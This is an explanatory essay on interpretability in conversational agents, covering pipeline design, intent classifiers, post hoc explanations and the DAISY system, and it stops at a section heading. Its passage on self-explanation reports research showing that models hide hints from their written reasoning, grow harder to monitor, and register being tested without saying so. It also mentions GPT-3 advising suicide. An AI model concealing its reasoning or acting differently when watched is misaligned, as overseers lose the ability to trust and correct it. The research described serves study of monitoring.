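# Black-box models in conversational agents: why they are kept out of decisions, and when an opaque intent classifier is acceptable

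## How a conversational agent reads, decides and replies

A conversational agent is a computer program that talks with people in text or speech. Banks, airlines and clinics use them to answer questions and carry out routine requests. The survey *Conversational Agents* (Wahde and Virgolin, 2022) separates chatbots from task-oriented agents. A chatbot keeps up casual conversation on almost any topic. Little depends on what it says, and many chatbots give different answers if someone asks them twice where they were born. A task-oriented agent performs a task, such as booking a flight or moving money, and its answers have to be definite and consistent. Many writers call both kinds chatbots, which obscures the fact that errors matter more in task-oriented agents.

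ELIZA, a chatbot from 1966, matched the user's sentence against stored patterns and reused parts of it in the reply, so that "I'm depressed" could produce "I'm sorry to hear that you are depressed". GUS, a travel-planning system from 1977, established the standard design for task-oriented agents. According to the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), this design dominated industry for more than thirty years and was used in phone assistants like Apple's Siri.

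Suppose a customer types "I lost my wallet" into a bank's app. The bank's agent can freeze a card until the customer unfreezes it, cancel it permanently, or order a new one. The message doesn't mention any of these actions, or even a card. *Task-Oriented Dialogue with In-Context Learning* (Bocklisch, Werkmeister and colleagues, 2024) uses this sentence to show that customers describe their situation instead of naming one of the tasks developers have defined. If the wallet is probably under a car seat, the agent should freeze the card, because cancelling it would needlessly leave the customer without one for days. If a thief has the wallet, ordering a new card without blocking the old one would leave the thief free to use it.

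### The pipeline

Most task-oriented agents split the work into input processing, decision-making and output processing. Researchers call this the pipeline model. A voice agent also needs speech recognition before these steps and speech synthesis after them.

Input processing turns the message into an intent and a set of slots. An intent is one item from a fixed list of things a user may want, such as "freeze card". A slot is a detail the task needs, such as which card to freeze. "Freeze my debit card, I left it on the train" supplies both, while "I lost my wallet" doesn't specify a card or what the user wants done.

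Developers can write this step by hand, with a rule that sends any message containing "freeze" and "card" to the intent "freeze card". Such rules are easy to read, and they miss every wording that nobody thought of. Most systems therefore learn from examples. People label a large set of messages with the right intents and slots, and a training program adjusts the parameters of a neural network until the network's outputs match the labels. The result is an intent classifier. For each new message it computes a raw score z for every intent and converts the raw scores into shares that add up to 1, with a formula called softmax:

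p(i) = exp(z(i)) / [exp(z(1)) + exp(z(2)) + … + exp(z(n))]

For example, invented raw scores of 2.0 for "freeze card", 1.6 for "replace card" and 1.2 for "cancel card" give shares of 0.47, 0.32 and 0.21. "Freeze card" has the largest share, but its lead is too small to act on.

The dialogue manager then receives the intents with their scores and the slots, and it keeps a record of the conversation so far, called the dialogue state. It uses these to choose the next move. One common rule depends on confidence. Jurafsky and Martin describe a scheme with three thresholds, applied to the output of speech recognition. Below the lowest threshold, the agent rejects the message and says it did not understand. Between the lowest and the middle, it asks for explicit confirmation ("Is that correct?"). Between the middle and the highest, it confirms in passing by repeating its interpretation inside the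 next question. Above the highest, it proceeds without confirming. Explicit confirmation makes errors easy to correct but slows the conversation. When several interpretations are plausible, as with the wallet, the agent can instead ask a clarification question and let the customer choose.

Once the intent is clear, the dialogue manager runs a flow, a written procedure whose steps and branches it executes the same way every time. A flow for cancelling a card might look like this:

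```
cancel card
  ask which card, unless the customer has already named it
  freeze that card
  ask: "Cancelling is permanent. Shall I go ahead?"
     yes: cancel the card, then start the flow "replace card"
     no:  leave the card frozen and explain how to unfreeze it
```

The oldest agents made customers answer questions in a fixed order. GUS and its successors let customers fill the slots in any order, including several in one sentence, and ask only for the ones still missing.

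Output processing puts the chosen move into words. The dialogue manager sends it a dialogue act, which is a short formal description of the move, along with the slot values. A template can turn these into a sentence ("I have frozen your {card}"), or a neural network can write a sentence with placeholders, which ordinary code then fills with the values. For the lost wallet, everything the steps pass to one another fits in a small table.

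| Step | What comes in | What goes out |
|---|---|---|
| Input processing | "I lost my wallet" | freeze card 0.47, replace card 0.32, cancel card 0.21; card: unknown |
| Dialogue manager | the scores, the empty slot, the dialogue state | clarify (freeze, replace, cancel) |
| Output processing | the dialogue act | "Would you like to freeze your card, order a new one, or cancel it?" |

A person at the bank can log and inspect everything in the right-hand column, but these records don't necessarily show how each item was produced.

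### Opaque, interpretable, explained

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) calls a model a black box if it is too complicated for any human to comprehend, or if its owner keeps it secret. Deep neural networks are usually black boxes because they are too complicated, and publishing their parameters does not make them comprehensible. An engineer could print every parameter in the intent classifier, repeat the arithmetic by hand, and still not know why "freeze card" scored 0.47 rather than 0.25.

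An interpretable system, such as the flow for cancelling a card, consists of steps that a person can read, check and correct. Wahde and Virgolin call such steps interpretable primitives. Examples are if-then rules and sorting functions, each of which does something recognisable without relying on a huge number of parameters acting together.

An interpretable agent need not be simple, and Wahde and Virgolin hold that one could in principle behave with as much sophistication as a neural agent. Lipton (2016) points out in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that a decision tree may be enormous while the path from its root to any one leaf stays short. Similarly, a bank's agent with several hundred flows is too large for any employee to keep in mind, but an employee who wants to know why it cancelled a particular card has perhaps a dozen steps to read.

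A program can be deterministic, giving the same output whenever it gets the same input, and still be opaque. A trained neural network is one example, if its parameters stay fixed and nothing in it draws random numbers. Hand-written rules can be nearly as opaque, depending on how the developers wrote them. Lipton denies that rule-based systems are interpretable by nature, because an unwieldy list of rules may be less transparent than a compact neural network. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) ties the point to cognitive load, which limits how large a model can be before a person can no longer work out its output by inspecting it whole. Bocklisch and colleagues, who build conversational agents at the software company Rasa, report that at several hundred intents, developers struggle to remember what each one covers. Because the dialogue manager expects particular sequences of intents,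 a change to one definition can break conversations elsewhere, even though all of that code is deterministic.

Some developers keep the black-box model and add a post hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the model gives its output. Often this is a second, simpler model that imitates the first. Rudin objects that if the explanation matched the original model perfectly, nobody would need the original. The explanation must therefore differ somewhere. If it agrees with the model on 90% of cases, it is wrong on the other 10%, and nothing shows which cases those are. Even an explanation that reproduced every output could misdescribe how the model calculated them. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary model that US courts use in parole and bail decisions. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simpler model to its scores, found that the simpler model depended on race, and accused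 COMPAS of the same. Rudin replies that COMPAS possibly does not depend on race, beyond the correlation of race with age and criminal history.

For the lost wallet, an explanation might highlight "lost" as the word that most raised the score for "freeze card", and highlight the same word for "cancel card". Rudin shows this happening with images, where the regions highlighted as evidence of a husky look essentially the same as those highlighted for a transverse flute. Wahde and Virgolin add that such explanations apply only to a single case, so a good explanation of one message may not hold for a similar one.

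Lipton takes a more favorable view of post hoc explanations. They can provide useful information without revealing the mechanism, and people explain their own decisions this way, since nobody can report what their neurons did. A developer who notices that the classifier relies heavily on the word "wallet" may well find a gap in the training examples. Explanations are therefore useful for debugging, but they do not make the classifier interpretable, because an interpretable system's own steps show how it reached its output.

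### Three designs

In a fully written agent, people write the patterns for reading input, the flows for making decisions and the templates for replies, so staff can trace any error to a line of text. The agent typically fails when a customer writes something the patterns don't cover, such as "my purse is gone", and it replies that it did not understand.

A hybrid agent, such as Bank of America's assistant Erica, uses a learned model to read requests and written procedures to decide what to do. Fortune's *Inside Bank of America's build once AI strategy* (2026) reports that the bank started with open-source language models, including Google's neural network BERT, and designed the system to let it swap models later. Erica's responses come from a curated library. Bank of America (2025) puts the library at more than 700 responses and counts over 75,000 updates to the system since launch. American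 Banker's *How Bank of America's Erica does the work of 11,000 people* describes a typical request. A customer types a sentence about sending Jorge $20 for lunch, and Erica matches it to a payment through the transfer service Zelle, finds Jorge among the contacts, fills in the amount and memo, and shows the customer the result to confirm. Locking and replacing cards are among the most common requests.

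The bank's technology chief, Hari Gopalkrishnan, told American Banker that large language models were unsuitable because even a 2% rate of wrong statements to customers would be too high. An intent classifier also makes errors, and the article doesn't report how often Erica misreads a message. The bank says more than 98% of users find the information they need, but that figure may include customers whose first message was misread and who succeeded on a second try.

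A hybrid can also use a large language model to read messages. According to VentureBeat's *Wells Fargo's AI assistant just crossed 245 million interactions*, Wells Fargo's software transcribes speech, strips out personal data and sends the remaining text to a Google model, which returns only the intent and the relevant details. The bank's own systems do the rest. CALM, a hybrid from Rasa, uses a language model to translate messages into commands for written flows.

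In the remaining design, a single language model does all three steps. Developers describe the bank's rules to it in prose and connect it to tools, functions of the bank's software that the model can call, such as one that freezes a card. The model reads "I lost my wallet", chooses a tool call or a question, and writes the reply. No separate program gives it an intent, and no flow constrains the order of steps. The bank can log the tool calls, but the choice between freezing and cancelling happens inside the network. Bocklisch and colleagues object that the developer then no longer controls the logic of the task. Their description is fair, though they sell the alternative. But a language model may still find a sensible course when no flow fits, as with a customer who has lost a wallet abroad and must pay a hotel tonight. Steven Ramirez, a consultant, told American Banker that language models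 have this advantage in unfamiliar situations, but complained that asking the same question five times brings five different answers.

### Precision and recall

Comparing these designs requires counting wrong actions separately from failures to act. Suppose the bank receives 1,000 messages, 50 of them from customers who need a card frozen. The classifier labels 40 messages "freeze card", 36 correctly and 4 incorrectly, and misses the other 14 customers who need a freeze.

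Precision is the share of the classifier's "freeze card" labels that are correct, or 36 / (36 + 4) = 90%. Recall is the share of customers needing a freeze that the classifier finds, or 36 / (36 + 14) = 72%. Accuracy would be 98.2%, since only 18 of 1,000 messages were misclassified. That figure is misleading because a classifier that never assigned "freeze card" would still reach 95% while finding none of the 50 customers who need a freeze.

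Raising one of these measures usually lowers the other. If the bank lets the classifier assign "freeze card" at a lower score, it might give 80 messages that label and get 48 right. Recall rises to 96% and precision drops to 60%, so 32 customers who asked about something else face a frozen card or at least an unnecessary question. Which threshold is better depends on how much harm each error does. F1, a common summary of the two measures, equals 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). It is 0.80 at the higher threshold and 0.74 at the lower one, but it doesn't reflect whether a missed theft is worse than a needless freeze. *DAISY* (Wahde and Virgolin, 2022) applies the same counts to the facts in an agent's answers, where a false positive is a wrong fact included and a false negative is a right one left out.

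Each of the three steps can run on readable rules or on a black-box model. An error in any of them can mean that the wrong card is blocked, or that no card is blocked and the customer doesn't know it. In a 2021 position paper, Wahde and Virgolin considered which of the steps may be opaque, and under what conditions.

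## The argument of 2021 and the objections to it

*The five Is* (Wahde and Virgolin, 2021) is a five-page position paper from Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden. It argues that black-box models should not be used in the parts of a conversational agent that make decisions. It mainly criticizes the use of deep neural networks that learn to converse from huge collections of dialogue, an approach that already dominated research in 2021.

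The argument starts from the opacity of neural networks, whose replies result from a huge number of parameters acting together. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion. Such a model can answer most questions sensibly and then fail badly, and nobody can tell in advance which question will cause the failure. Explanations come after the reply and cover one case at a time, so they do little to predict the next failure. Wahde and Virgolin cite a 2020 trial of GPT-3 as an assistant for people with mental health problems, in which the model advised a user posing as a depressed patient to commit suicide.

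The argument of 2021 also concerns training data. The collections are so large that no team can check them properly for prejudice, abuse or private details. Checking would also use up much of the effort saved by not writing rules by hand, which supporters of neural networks see as an advantage. The example given is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on the internet in 2016 and that learned from the people who talked to it. Within a few hours it was making racist and sexist remarks, and Microsoft shut it down for good.

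The paper's last and weakest premise is that lawmakers and users favour transparency. For lawmakers, it cites a proposed Algorithmic Accountability Act in the United States and the European Union's right to an explanation. But Rudin, on whom the paper relies elsewhere, had already noted that the European rule requires only an explanation, and that it's unclear whether the explanation has to be accurate. A company might satisfy such a rule with a black box and a poor post hoc account of it. For users, the paper cites a review of AI ethics guidelines, which organisations write rather than users.

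Both incidents are relevant to only part of the argument. Tay kept learning from strangers after its release, which an intent classifier with fixed parameters does not do. GPT-3 composed its advice with no written procedure to limit what it could tell a patient. The incidents are therefore reasons to keep a language model from deciding what a vulnerable person hears. Neither involved an opaque classifier that passes an intent to a readable program, and two incidents are too few to show how often such failures happen.

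### What the paper allows

The five principles of the title are interpretability, an inherent capability to explain, independent data, interactive learning and inquisitiveness. An interpretable agent keeps reading, deciding and replying separate, and decides in readable steps. Because each step carries its own description, the agent can explain its conclusions in ordinary language, for instance to a truck driver surprised by a suggestion. Independent data means storing facts apart from procedures, so an agent that guides museum visitors can move to another museum with a new set of facts. Interactive learning means that a person teaches the agent new tasks by talking to it. An inquisitive agent asks about gaps in its knowledge, such as whether Venus has moons, and stores new facts only after the user confirms them.

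Wahde and Virgolin ban black-box models only from the parts of the agent "directly concerned with decision-making". A black-box model may interpret the user's message, as long as it maps the message to one of a set of explicit sentences stating what users may want. If the match is imperfect, the agent should tell the user that it may need clarification. A black-box model may also reword a prepared reply if the meaning stays the same. The method by which an agent learns from its tutor may also be opaque, as long as the finished agent is interpretable.

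Opacity and unchecked data are problems for an intent classifier too, and the paper only implies its reason for allowing one. The reason is presumably that a classifier chooses from a fixed list of intents. It can choose the wrong intent but can't add a new one, so the developers can write down every wrong intent it could produce beforehand, which they couldn't do for everything GPT-3 might tell a patient.

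The paper addresses the remaining danger in one sentence, which says that researchers should study how to identify and minimise the risks where a black-box model may influence a decision, such as by identifying an intent. It gives no acceptable error rate and no way to measure one. Its only concrete safeguard is asking the customer for clarification, which depends on the classifier's scores being uncertain. If "replace card" scores 0.97 while a thief is using the customer's card, the agent has no reason to ask. The paper also does not explain how to check that a reworded reply keeps its meaning. A network that changes "I have frozen your card" to "I have blocked your card" may leave a customer believing that the card is permanently disabled.

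The argument also depends heavily on the word "directly". An intent classifier chooses which flow will run, and for "I lost my wallet" that choice is most of the decision. Developers could define one intent for each action the bank can take, which would reduce the dialogue manager to a lookup table. Such an agent would formally follow the rule even though its black-box model made all the important decisions. The split protects the customer only if the written part does something substantial, such as establishing which card the customer means or asking for confirmation before an irreversible step.

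Leslie (2019), in *Understanding artificial intelligence ethics and safety*, a guide to public-sector AI from Britain's Alan Turing Institute, instead judges opacity by what depends on the output. By this criterion, a spam filter needs less scrutiny than a program that looks for cancer in blood samples. Leslie accepts that some uses can tolerate a lack of explanation, but regards opacity as potentially very harmful where the data may carry traces of discrimination. Leslie's criterion and Wahde and Virgolin's rule mostly agree on a bank's card requests. They disagree when misreading a message is itself dangerous, as when an agent has to recognise that the sender is at risk of suicide. Wahde and Virgolin's rule permits a black-box model there because the task is input processing, while Leslie's criterion would demand great caution.

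### The second largest city in France

To show what readable decision-making looks like, Wahde and Virgolin give a program that answers the question "which is the second largest city in France?" In plain words, it runs as follows:

```
find all cities in France              -> list 1
sort list 1 by population, ascending   -> list 2
take the second item of list 2         -> city
read off the name of that city         -> answer
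```

The program is wrong. Ascending order puts the smallest city first, so the second item is the second smallest. With a database containing only Paris, Marseille, Lyon and Toulouse, it would answer Lyon instead of Marseille. With a full database it would name some very small town.

The mistake appears three times in the paper: in the program, in the explanation the agent would give a user ("I sorted them in ascending order"), and in a sample lesson where a tutor dictates the same step and the agent replies "Understood". The authors also suggest reusing the sequence on a bus to answer "What is the second stop after this?" Ascending order is correct there, since the passenger wants the second nearest stop.

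This small error illustrates both the case for readable programs and its limits. Anyone who reads the second line with the question in mind can see the fault and fix it by changing one word. A neural network that named the wrong city would have no such line. Yet two experts in interpretable AI wrote the error three times and it went into print, so a readable program still has to be checked. A single test question would have exposed the fault faster than reading did, because the answer would have been absurd. The agent's explanation would have repeated the error, because it would have described the program accurately.

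### Does readability cost accuracy?

Wahde and Virgolin themselves raise the objection that black-box models perform remarkably well, partly because current hardware suits them, and that nobody knows whether agents built on the five principles could match that performance. Citing Rudin, they reply that there is no fundamental reason why interpretability should reduce accuracy, and that researchers should at least investigate the matter. They add that an agent's readable steps need only be able to express the computations its task requires, not every possible computation.

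Rudin objects to post hoc explanations and also argues that the supposed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is often a myth, citing evidence from several fields. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Understanding the results helped far more, because it led the team to find faulty data and false assumptions. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a contest to build a black-box model of loan default and explain it. One team instead submitted an interpretable model, which performed as well as the black boxes and won a prize.

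Her best-known comparison concerns the court model COMPAS, which takes in more than 130 factors. On data from Broward County, Florida, three if-then rules about age, sex and prior offences had similar error rates. An algorithm called CORELS found these rules by minimising

(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules)

The number λ sets how heavily complexity is penalised. At λ = 0.01, CORELS adds a rule only if the rule removes at least one percentage point of error. Minimising the sum of the error and this penalty is computationally hard, but CORELS did it for the Florida data in under a minute.

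Rudin also suggests why simple models might do well so often. Many different models can usually fit a finite dataset with nearly the same accuracy, and she calls these a Rashomon set. If the set is large and varied, it probably includes a model that people can understand. She presents this as a conjecture. It is less promising for language, because there may be many accurate models of what customers mean, but all of them may be huge, since meaning depends on thousands of words and how people combine them.

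Her evidence comes largely from tables, with columns such as age and number of prior offences, so she limits her claim to structured data with meaningful features. She grants that the choice of algorithm matters for images and speech, where the raw input is pixels or sound. For images, she can point to neural networks that compare parts of a picture with stored examples, such as the head of a typical sparrow, and are about as accurate as the opaque networks they came from. She offers no equivalent for conversation. A customer's message is more like a photograph than a row in a table, so her work gives little reason to expect a readable intent classifier to be as accurate as a neural one.

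The dialogue manager, by contrast, works with tabular data. The classifier has already turned the message into an intent and some slots, and the bank's records show which cards the customer holds and whether one is already frozen. Rudin's evidence therefore supports readable rules in the dialogue manager, where Wahde and Virgolin insist on them, but offers little support for requiring them in the classifier, where the two allow a black box. Wahde and Virgolin don't make this argument, but it defends their position better than the general claim that interpretability need not reduce performance.

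However, turning a message into a row of data discards any detail that has no column. If a customer has lost a wallet abroad and must pay a hotel tonight, the dialogue manager may receive only "freeze card", and no rule, however accurate, can respond to the missing details. For requests like this, the performance objection still holds, and it has grown stronger as language models have improved.

### Rules by the hundred

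A set of readable rules can also grow too long to read. Rudin blames part of this on poor methods, which may use 200 conditions where five would give the same accuracy. A system that needs many rules can still explain a single decision briefly, as with Lipton's decision trees. In Rudin's example, a bank refuses a loan if any of several hundred conditions holds, such as "at least four bad past trades", and it needs to show the applicant only one that holds.

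The trick works in only one direction, because explaining why the bank granted a loan would require showing that every one of the several hundred conditions failed. Rudin assumes that nobody will ask for that explanation. Customers of a conversational agent will ask, because some of the worst failures are failures to act. In a system of written flows, explaining why the agent cancelled a card is simple, but explaining why it didn't freeze the card may require someone to check every rule that could have frozen it. Wahde and Virgolin hope to contain the problem by making each step do something substantial, so that even a long program stays readable, but they leave the choice of steps to further work.

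### Testing instead of reading

Another objection is based on an analogy with medicine. Doctors prescribe drugs that did well in trials even when nobody fully understands how they work. By the same reasoning, a bank could judge an agent by its accuracy in tests rather than by whether anyone can explain how it works.

One reply is that a test result may not hold outside the test. Rudin describes a neural network for reading chest x-rays that relied on the word "portable" printed in the images, which indicated the type of x-ray machine rather than the condition of the patient's lungs. A model like this can score well until a hospital buys new equipment. She thinks an interpretable model would have revealed the problem, but concedes that a post hoc explanation would have too.

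Rare failures are a second difficulty, and the one that worries Wahde and Virgolin. If an agent fails in a fraction p of conversations, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is 5% when p ≈ 3/n. A bank that tests 3,000 typical conversations and sees no wrongful cancellation can therefore be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 1 in 1,000. With a million conversations a year, that still allows for up to about a thousand wrongful cancellations.

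Reading a written flow can show that certain failures are impossible, which testing can't do. In the flow for cancelling a card, the only route to cancellation goes through the question "Shall I go ahead?", so no opening message can lead to a cancellation before the customer sees that question. This is a stronger argument for keeping black-box models out of decisions than any appeal to explanations, because the flow prevents a class of failures rather than explaining them afterwards. The protection is incomplete if a neural network also interprets the customer's answer, since it could mistake a "no" for a "yes". Having the customer answer with a pair of buttons would remove that risk.

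An intent classifier offers no such route to inspect, so developers have to test it. It is well suited to testing, because people can label a few thousand messages with the correct intents and count the classifier's errors for each intent. The medical analogy is therefore sound for the step where Wahde and Virgolin permit a black box, provided that the test messages resemble the real ones and the bank repeats the tests when its customers or products change.

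### What people do with a transparent model

The argument so far rests on the assumption that people judge a system better if they can see how it works. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this in four experiments with 3,800 participants. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. Some saw the model's formula, and others saw only its predictions. The formula used either two features of the apartment or all eight. For most apartments every group received identical predictions, so any difference in behaviour came from the presentation.

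People who saw the short formula were best at guessing what the model would predict. They did not follow its predictions any more closely than people with the eight-feature black box, although following them would have improved their estimates. The researchers then showed everyone an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model priced it far too high because it added $350,000 per bathroom. Participants who could see the formula, which showed the reason for the error, corrected the price less than those who couldn't. A repeat with lower prices gave the same result.

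Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the formula overwhelmed people and distracted them from the odd apartment. In their last experiment, they added a note pointing out unusual combinations of rooms, and the disadvantage essentially disappeared. In another experiment, participants wrote down their own estimate before they saw the model, and those with a clear model corrected errors better than in the first two experiments.

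He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025), in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, studied explanations given in conversation. At Delft University of Technology, 306 people judged ten loan applications, first alone and then with advice from an AI system that was right 70% of the time. One group received only the advice. The others could also explore explanations of the advice, on a dashboard or by talking to an agent. The two middle columns below show how often people changed a wrong answer when the advice was right, and how often they kept a right answer when the advice was wrong.

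| Explanations | Changed to right advice | Kept own right answer | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | 57% | 62% |
| Dashboard | 50% | 29% | 65% |
| Scripted agent | 60% | 23% | 67% |
| Scripted agent that took up the user's own reasons | 52% | 26% | 64% |
| Agent built on GPT-4 | 48% | 11% | 63% |

Explanations made people more willing to accept advice of either kind, and the differences in final accuracy were not statistically significant. The group with the GPT-4 agent spent the most time on the task, averaging about an hour compared with 22 minutes for the group without explanations. It was also the worst at identifying which features influenced the AI system's advice. He et al. suspect an illusion of explanatory depth, in which a fluent explanation leaves people believing they understand more than they do.

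These studies weaken the case for explanation as a safeguard for ordinary users. Defenders of the five principles can reply that the explanations studied were mainly post hoc, a kind Rudin distrusts anyway. But an agent that truthfully describes its own steps could persuade people in the same way. A user who asks about French cities and hears a calm account of how the agent found, sorted and selected them may well accept the name of a village.

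The two studies do less to weaken the case for interpretability for developers, mainly because neither tested it. The participants were laypeople making a judgement with a model's help. A developer who investigates a wrongly cancelled card already knows that something went wrong and has time to trace it. The apartment experiments still suggest that, as a precaution, software should flag unusual conversations for the staff who review them, since a reviewer who sees every step on the screen may overlook what is odd about the case.

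### Can language models explain themselves?

When Wahde and Virgolin wrote, a language model typically gave only an answer. Many current models first write a chain of thought, a passage of reasoning in ordinary language. If that passage reliably showed why the model chose to freeze a card, the premise that the model is opaque would be much weaker.

Researchers test whether a model's written reasoning is faithful by planting a cause for its answer and seeing whether the reasoning mentions it. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes early tests in which researchers arranged example questions so that the position of the correct answer followed a pattern, or attributed an answer to an authority. The models' answers shifted accordingly, but their written reasoning never mentioned the pattern or the authority. Newer models do better. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reviews the evidence and concludes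 that models trained to reason at length are more faithful than others but still "far from perfect". *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites one study in which such models disclosed their use of a hint in only 1–20% of cases, and another that measured the faithfulness of twelve open-weight models at between 39.7% and 89.9%. In the second study, training method predicted faithfulness better than model size did.

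The difficulty of the task matters too. According to *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to reach the answer, but can otherwise be "performative", with the model continuing to produce text long after it has settled on an answer. If so, the reasoning is least trustworthy on tasks that are easy for a current model, such as choosing between freezing and cancelling a card. The routine decisions that a bank would most like to automate may therefore come with the least informative explanations.

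*Position* (2026) describes a more practical test, in which a tester changes the factor in the prompt that was decisive according to the model's written reasoning, then checks whether the answer changes as the reasoning implies. For example, if the only reason given for freezing a card is that the customer mislaid it, the tester can rewrite the message to say it was stolen. Explanations that pass many such tests would help to predict behaviour, which answers part of the 2021 complaint. The paper proposes training models to be consistent in this way, but warns that, for now, chains of thought are not guaranteed to be faithful.

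A more direct approach is to look inside the network. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed at a full account of how neural networks produce their behaviour. In December 2026, Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now concentrates on work that can help with safety within about 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). One of Lindsey's reasons bears on self-explanation. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. As models improve, their written reasoning may therefore show less of what produced the answer.

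Some newer tools translate a network's internal activity into text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one model to describe the activity in words and a second to reconstruct the activity from the description alone. If the reconstruction is close, the description must contain real information about the activity. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases in which the model had registered that it was being tested, although its output didn't mention this. However, the training does not explicitly reward faithful descriptions, so these are still post hoc explanations, with a better check than most. Lindsey argues that monitoring a model's internal activity directly becomes more urgent as its written reasoning reveals less.

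Cammarata takes a more hopeful view in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that researchers misread early evidence when they concluded that networks mix unrelated concepts together. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of the units examined had one main function, and only 2–4% remained unexplained. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, calls this view a working hypothesis. Even if it holds, a bank with a label for each neuron would still need to work out how millions of them combined to cancel a particular card and what they would do with the next message.

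## DAISY: readable rules behind a neural sentence matcher

Wahde and Virgolin followed their position paper with a working program, DAISY (Dialogue Architecture for Intelligent Systems). Wahde first described this dialogue manager in 2019, and the two researchers later extended it to cover all five principles. To compare it with neural agents, they used a neural network to match users' requests to those already stored in DAISY. This design follows the 2021 rule because a black-box model interprets the message and readable steps determine what to do about it.

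### Items and actions

DAISY keeps facts separate from procedures. Each fact is stored in a data item, which has an identifier and a list of tags with values. For example, the item for Paris gives its categories (city and capital) and its country.

The procedures consist of input items, cognitive items and output items. An input item holds patterns for recognising a request. When a message matches one of them, the agent runs the cognitive item that belongs to it, which is a chain of small operations called cognitive actions. An output item then puts the result into words, picking at random among several sentences with the same meaning. For "Which is the largest city in France?" the chain looks roughly like this:

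```
FindAll         items in the category "city"    -> list 1
FindAll         items in list 1 within France   -> list 2
SortDescending  list 2 by population            -> list 3
GetElement      first item of list 3            -> city
GetValue        name of that city               -> answer
```

A chain can also branch. If someone asks a restaurant's agent for vegetarian dishes, the agent collects and counts them, then moves to one output item if there are none and to another if there are some. Wahde and Virgolin needed 15 kinds of action for their experiments, and had defined all of them by the third of the six requests they taught. They expect the number to grow very slowly as agents take on more tasks. Six requests are weak evidence for that, especially since all six only look up facts and none makes a change, such as cancelling a card.

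Every action also has a template sentence that describes it. FindAll with the category "city" produces "I retrieved all items in the city category". The agent joins these sentences with words like "next" and "finally" and keeps the result in case the user asks how it reached its answer, so the explanation is not post hoc. *Models with Verbally Enunciated Explanations* (Wahde, 2024) gives a newer example, in which the agent explains how it found the second largest city in France. This time it sorted the cities in descending order, and the answer is Marseille.

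### Teaching by conversation

Developers can write the chains in an editor, but DAISY can also learn them from someone who doesn't program. The teacher begins with a phrase such as "Let me teach you something" and then dictates the steps. Each kind of action has its own trigger phrases. Telling the agent to consider all cities in France adds the two FindAll actions, and telling it to sort by population in descending order adds the sort. "Then present the value found" ends the chain and creates an output item. Finally, the teacher gives the question the chain should answer, which becomes the input item.

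The agent then tries to generalise. It finds France listed in its data as a country, along with others, and asks whether it may answer the same question about them. If the teacher agrees, the agent replaces "France" with a variable in the input pattern and in the second FindAll, so the one lesson covers every country in the data. If asked about the largest city in Paris, the agent still replies that it can't answer, because Paris is not a country.

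The teacher has to know the trigger phrases and break the task into steps, which is easier than programming but still takes skill. A lesson also covers only the teacher's wording of the question, so a rewording such as "What's France's biggest city?" matches no pattern.

### The opaque part

To handle other wordings, Wahde and Virgolin added the Universal Sentence Encoder, a neural network that Cer, Yang and colleagues at Google released in *Universal Sentence Encoder* (2018). It turns an English sentence into a vector of 512 numbers, and sentences with similar meanings tend to get similar vectors. Its training text came from Wikipedia, news sites, question-and-answer pages and discussion forums, plus a collection of labelled sentence pairs. According to the position paper, no team can properly check material of this kind.

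The usual measure of similarity between two vectors u and v is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

The numerator multiplies the vectors number by number and adds up the products, and the denominator multiplies their lengths. For example, u = (3, 4) and v = (4, 3) give (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. Vectors that point in the same direction score 1. Cer and colleagues preferred to convert the cosine into an angle, but this doesn't change which of several sentences is nearest.

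DAISY used cosine similarity to compare the user's request with each request it had learned, then ran the chain for the closest match. It filled the slots similarly by comparing each word of the request with the values in the database, so "inexpensive" could match "cheap" even though nobody had listed it as a synonym.

The matcher always finds a nearest taught request, even if none of them fits. Wahde and Virgolin suggest extending the agent to ask for confirmation when the score is too low. A minimum score would stop some errors, but sentences with opposite meanings can still score very high. Ralev, Baral and colleagues (2026) give one reason in *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization*, which is that a sentence's vector ends up resembling the sum of its parts' vectors if it has to stay close to them, and that sum doesn't depend on word order. "The dog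 bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" therefore land close together, and small words like "not" move the vector too little.

*Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) tested a safeguard in a working system that was supposed to flag any rewritten instruction whose meaning had changed. The safeguard missed all 56 changed instructions. In one, an instruction to withhold a study drug from participants with chest tightness became an instruction to administer it, and the two versions scored 0.96 for similarity. The test sets were small. The best encoders Frias tried were much better at telling reversals from paraphrases, but even those needed different cut-offs depending on how many words the two sentences shared, which the safeguard doesn't measure.

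Both papers studied newer encoders than DAISY's, but a bank that matched messages this way might confuse "freeze my card" with "unfreeze my card". When Ralev and colleagues trained encoders to notice such differences, the encoders got worse at ordinary search, by 8–9% for three small encoders and 40% for a larger one. They recommend using the cosine only to find candidates, and having a separate model compare the two sentences word by word before the system accepts a match. In their tests, the models that did this well were small neural networks, so an agent that followed the advice would have two black boxes in its input step instead of one.

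### DAISY against two neural agents

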